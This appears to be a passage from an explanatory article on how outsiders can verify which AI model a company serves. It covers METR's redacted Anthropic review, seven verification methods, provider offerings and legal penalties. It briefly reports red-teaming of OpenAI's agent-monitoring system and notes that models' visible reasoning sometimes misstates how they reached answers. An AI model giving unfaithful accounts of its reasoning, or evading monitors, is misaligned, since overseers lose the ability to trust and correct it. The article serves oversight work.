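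But readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate because of redactions. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of important evidence they affected. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

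Earlier reviews omitted less information. METR (2025) saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The comparison suggests that secrecy becomes a bigger problem as evaluators get closer to commercially valuable research.

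Anthropic also has some reason to worry about what outsiders might leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that it had had two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

None of these three reviews was designed to establish which model Anthropic's customers were using. METR worked from records such as benchmark scores and the dates when models became available to most employees. Those dates show that a model was in use inside the company, sometimes long before the public could have known, but they don't identify its weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model in its headings only as "Model 2", so a customer could not match it to a service by name.

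Other METR projects examined systems closer to the ones companies run. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. Those results apply to later users only if the company releases the version METR tested and doesn't change it. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in this system, which OpenAI was running at the time.

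All this work also relies on the company being fairly honest. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

### Seven ways to verify a model's work

Ansari's classification, published in September 2026, rates the readiness of 20 technical methods that could give a regulator stronger evidence, including seven for verification. A method is "currently deployable" if a major provider already sells the underlying technology, even if it would not satisfy a regulator. "Near-term" methods need roughly two to three more years of work, and those that "require R&D" need five to ten. The last column below is based on the methods' definitions, not on the ratings.

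| Method | What an outsider would get | Readiness | Identifies the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | A signed hardware report on the protected software and model | Near-term | Yes, if the report covers them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that committed weights produced the answer | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Certificate for each answer | A signed link between request, weights, hardware and answer | Requires R&D | Yes |
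| Signed tool calls | The provider's signature on a model's actions or reasoning | Currently deployable | No |
| Evaluation reports | A description of a test and its result | Currently deployable | No |
| Retrieval records | The documents given to the model and its citations | Currently deployable | No |
| Visible reasoning | The model's written reasoning, or a summary | Currently deployable | No |

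The four methods that companies already sell are the only ones that don't identify a model's weights. Of these, signed tool calls come closest. When a model uses an outside program, such as a search engine, it may have to send its earlier reasoning back to the provider before it can continue. Anthropic and Google sign this reasoning so that their own systems can detect tampering. According to Ansari, Anthropic's signatures also work across its own service, Amazon's and Google's. The signatures show that the reasoning came from Claude, but not that an auditor had examined that version. No provider yet offers signatures that a third party can verify independently.

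Readers of evaluation reports have to trust whoever ran the test, because none of the providers signs the results cryptographically. Retrieval records help a reader trace an answer to its sources, but the model writes the citations and may get them wrong. Visible reasoning can expose a bad plan, but models sometimes give reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning.

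The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed with Ansari on five. They rated the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, one step less ready than Ansari did.

Ansari also assessed each method against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability, and found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Zero-knowledge proofs were not adequate in any of the 12 combinations. This result probably reflects how much computation today's systems need more than any theoretical weakness, since a company cannot fake a sound proof by controlling its own machines.

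### Which providers offer attested inference

Ansari examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, and found that none offered customers attested inference through its API. Google and Amazon sold suitable protected machines but did not extend that protection to their model services in a form customers could use. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any attested inference service. Ansari concludes that product decisions are holding attested inference back, because the technology already exists.

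These documents date from 22 May 2026, so they could miss later launches. The finding still fits what Amazon has published about Bedrock, but it doesn't apply to the whole industry. Google's attested service, Private AI Compute, serves phones and other devices, not Vertex AI's business customers. Cohere, which was not in the sample, sells attested inference to businesses.

Ansari also left out Microsoft's Azure, on the grounds that it offers OpenAI's models with Microsoft's business controls added. That is a weak reason for someone trying to identify a running model, because Microsoft runs the models separately from OpenAI and behind its own filters.

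The broader finding still holds after these corrections, because none of these services publishes a way for an outsider to check that its weights match those of an audited model. Researchers' prototypes allow this check for small models.

### Penalties and proofs

One response is to rely more on the law. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report because of the company's redactions. He credited Anthropic with allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of publication. But a legislature that can compel evidence doesn't have to accept the same terms as an investigator the company invited.

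There is a good case that such powers reduce the need for technical proof. A company that secretly replaced an audited model would need engineers to deploy the substitute and would probably leave records. Investigators can demand those records and question the engineers, and California protects employees who report certain dangers. Investigators can also demand the system prompt, the filters and the company's reasons for a change, which a hash of the weights would not reveal.

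Penalties deter a company only if it expects a reasonable chance of being caught, though. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €30 million by serving a cheaper model while telling the Commission it had changed nothing. The maximum fine would be €300 million. Leaving aside damage to its reputation and the risk of a recall, the company would expect to profit from cheating unless the chance of being caught was above 10%. Technical checks would make the law more effective by raising that chance.

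The opposing view is that an audit without technical proof certifies only the model examined, at the time it was examined. METR's review of the 15 July models appeared almost four months later, on 5 November, and in the meantime METR had published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The review's conclusions about those models may still be right, but customers in November had no technical way to tell whether they applied to the service they were using. The US government rejected TikTok's plan partly because it doubted that monitors could tell a violation from ordinary business, and larger penalties would not have solved that problem.

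This argument is strongest when an auditor's finding concerns a particular model, such as its rate of harmful answers. It is weaker for findings about the company, such as whether it follows its safety framework, because these can remain accurate after the company replaces a model's weights. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of research is a finding about the company, so attestation would have added little to it.

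A regulator can also use legal powers to obtain technical proof. Ansari estimates that companies could comply with a requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting equipment that cloud providers already sell. The requirement would establish the audited model's identity only if it covered both the weights and the software that loads them.
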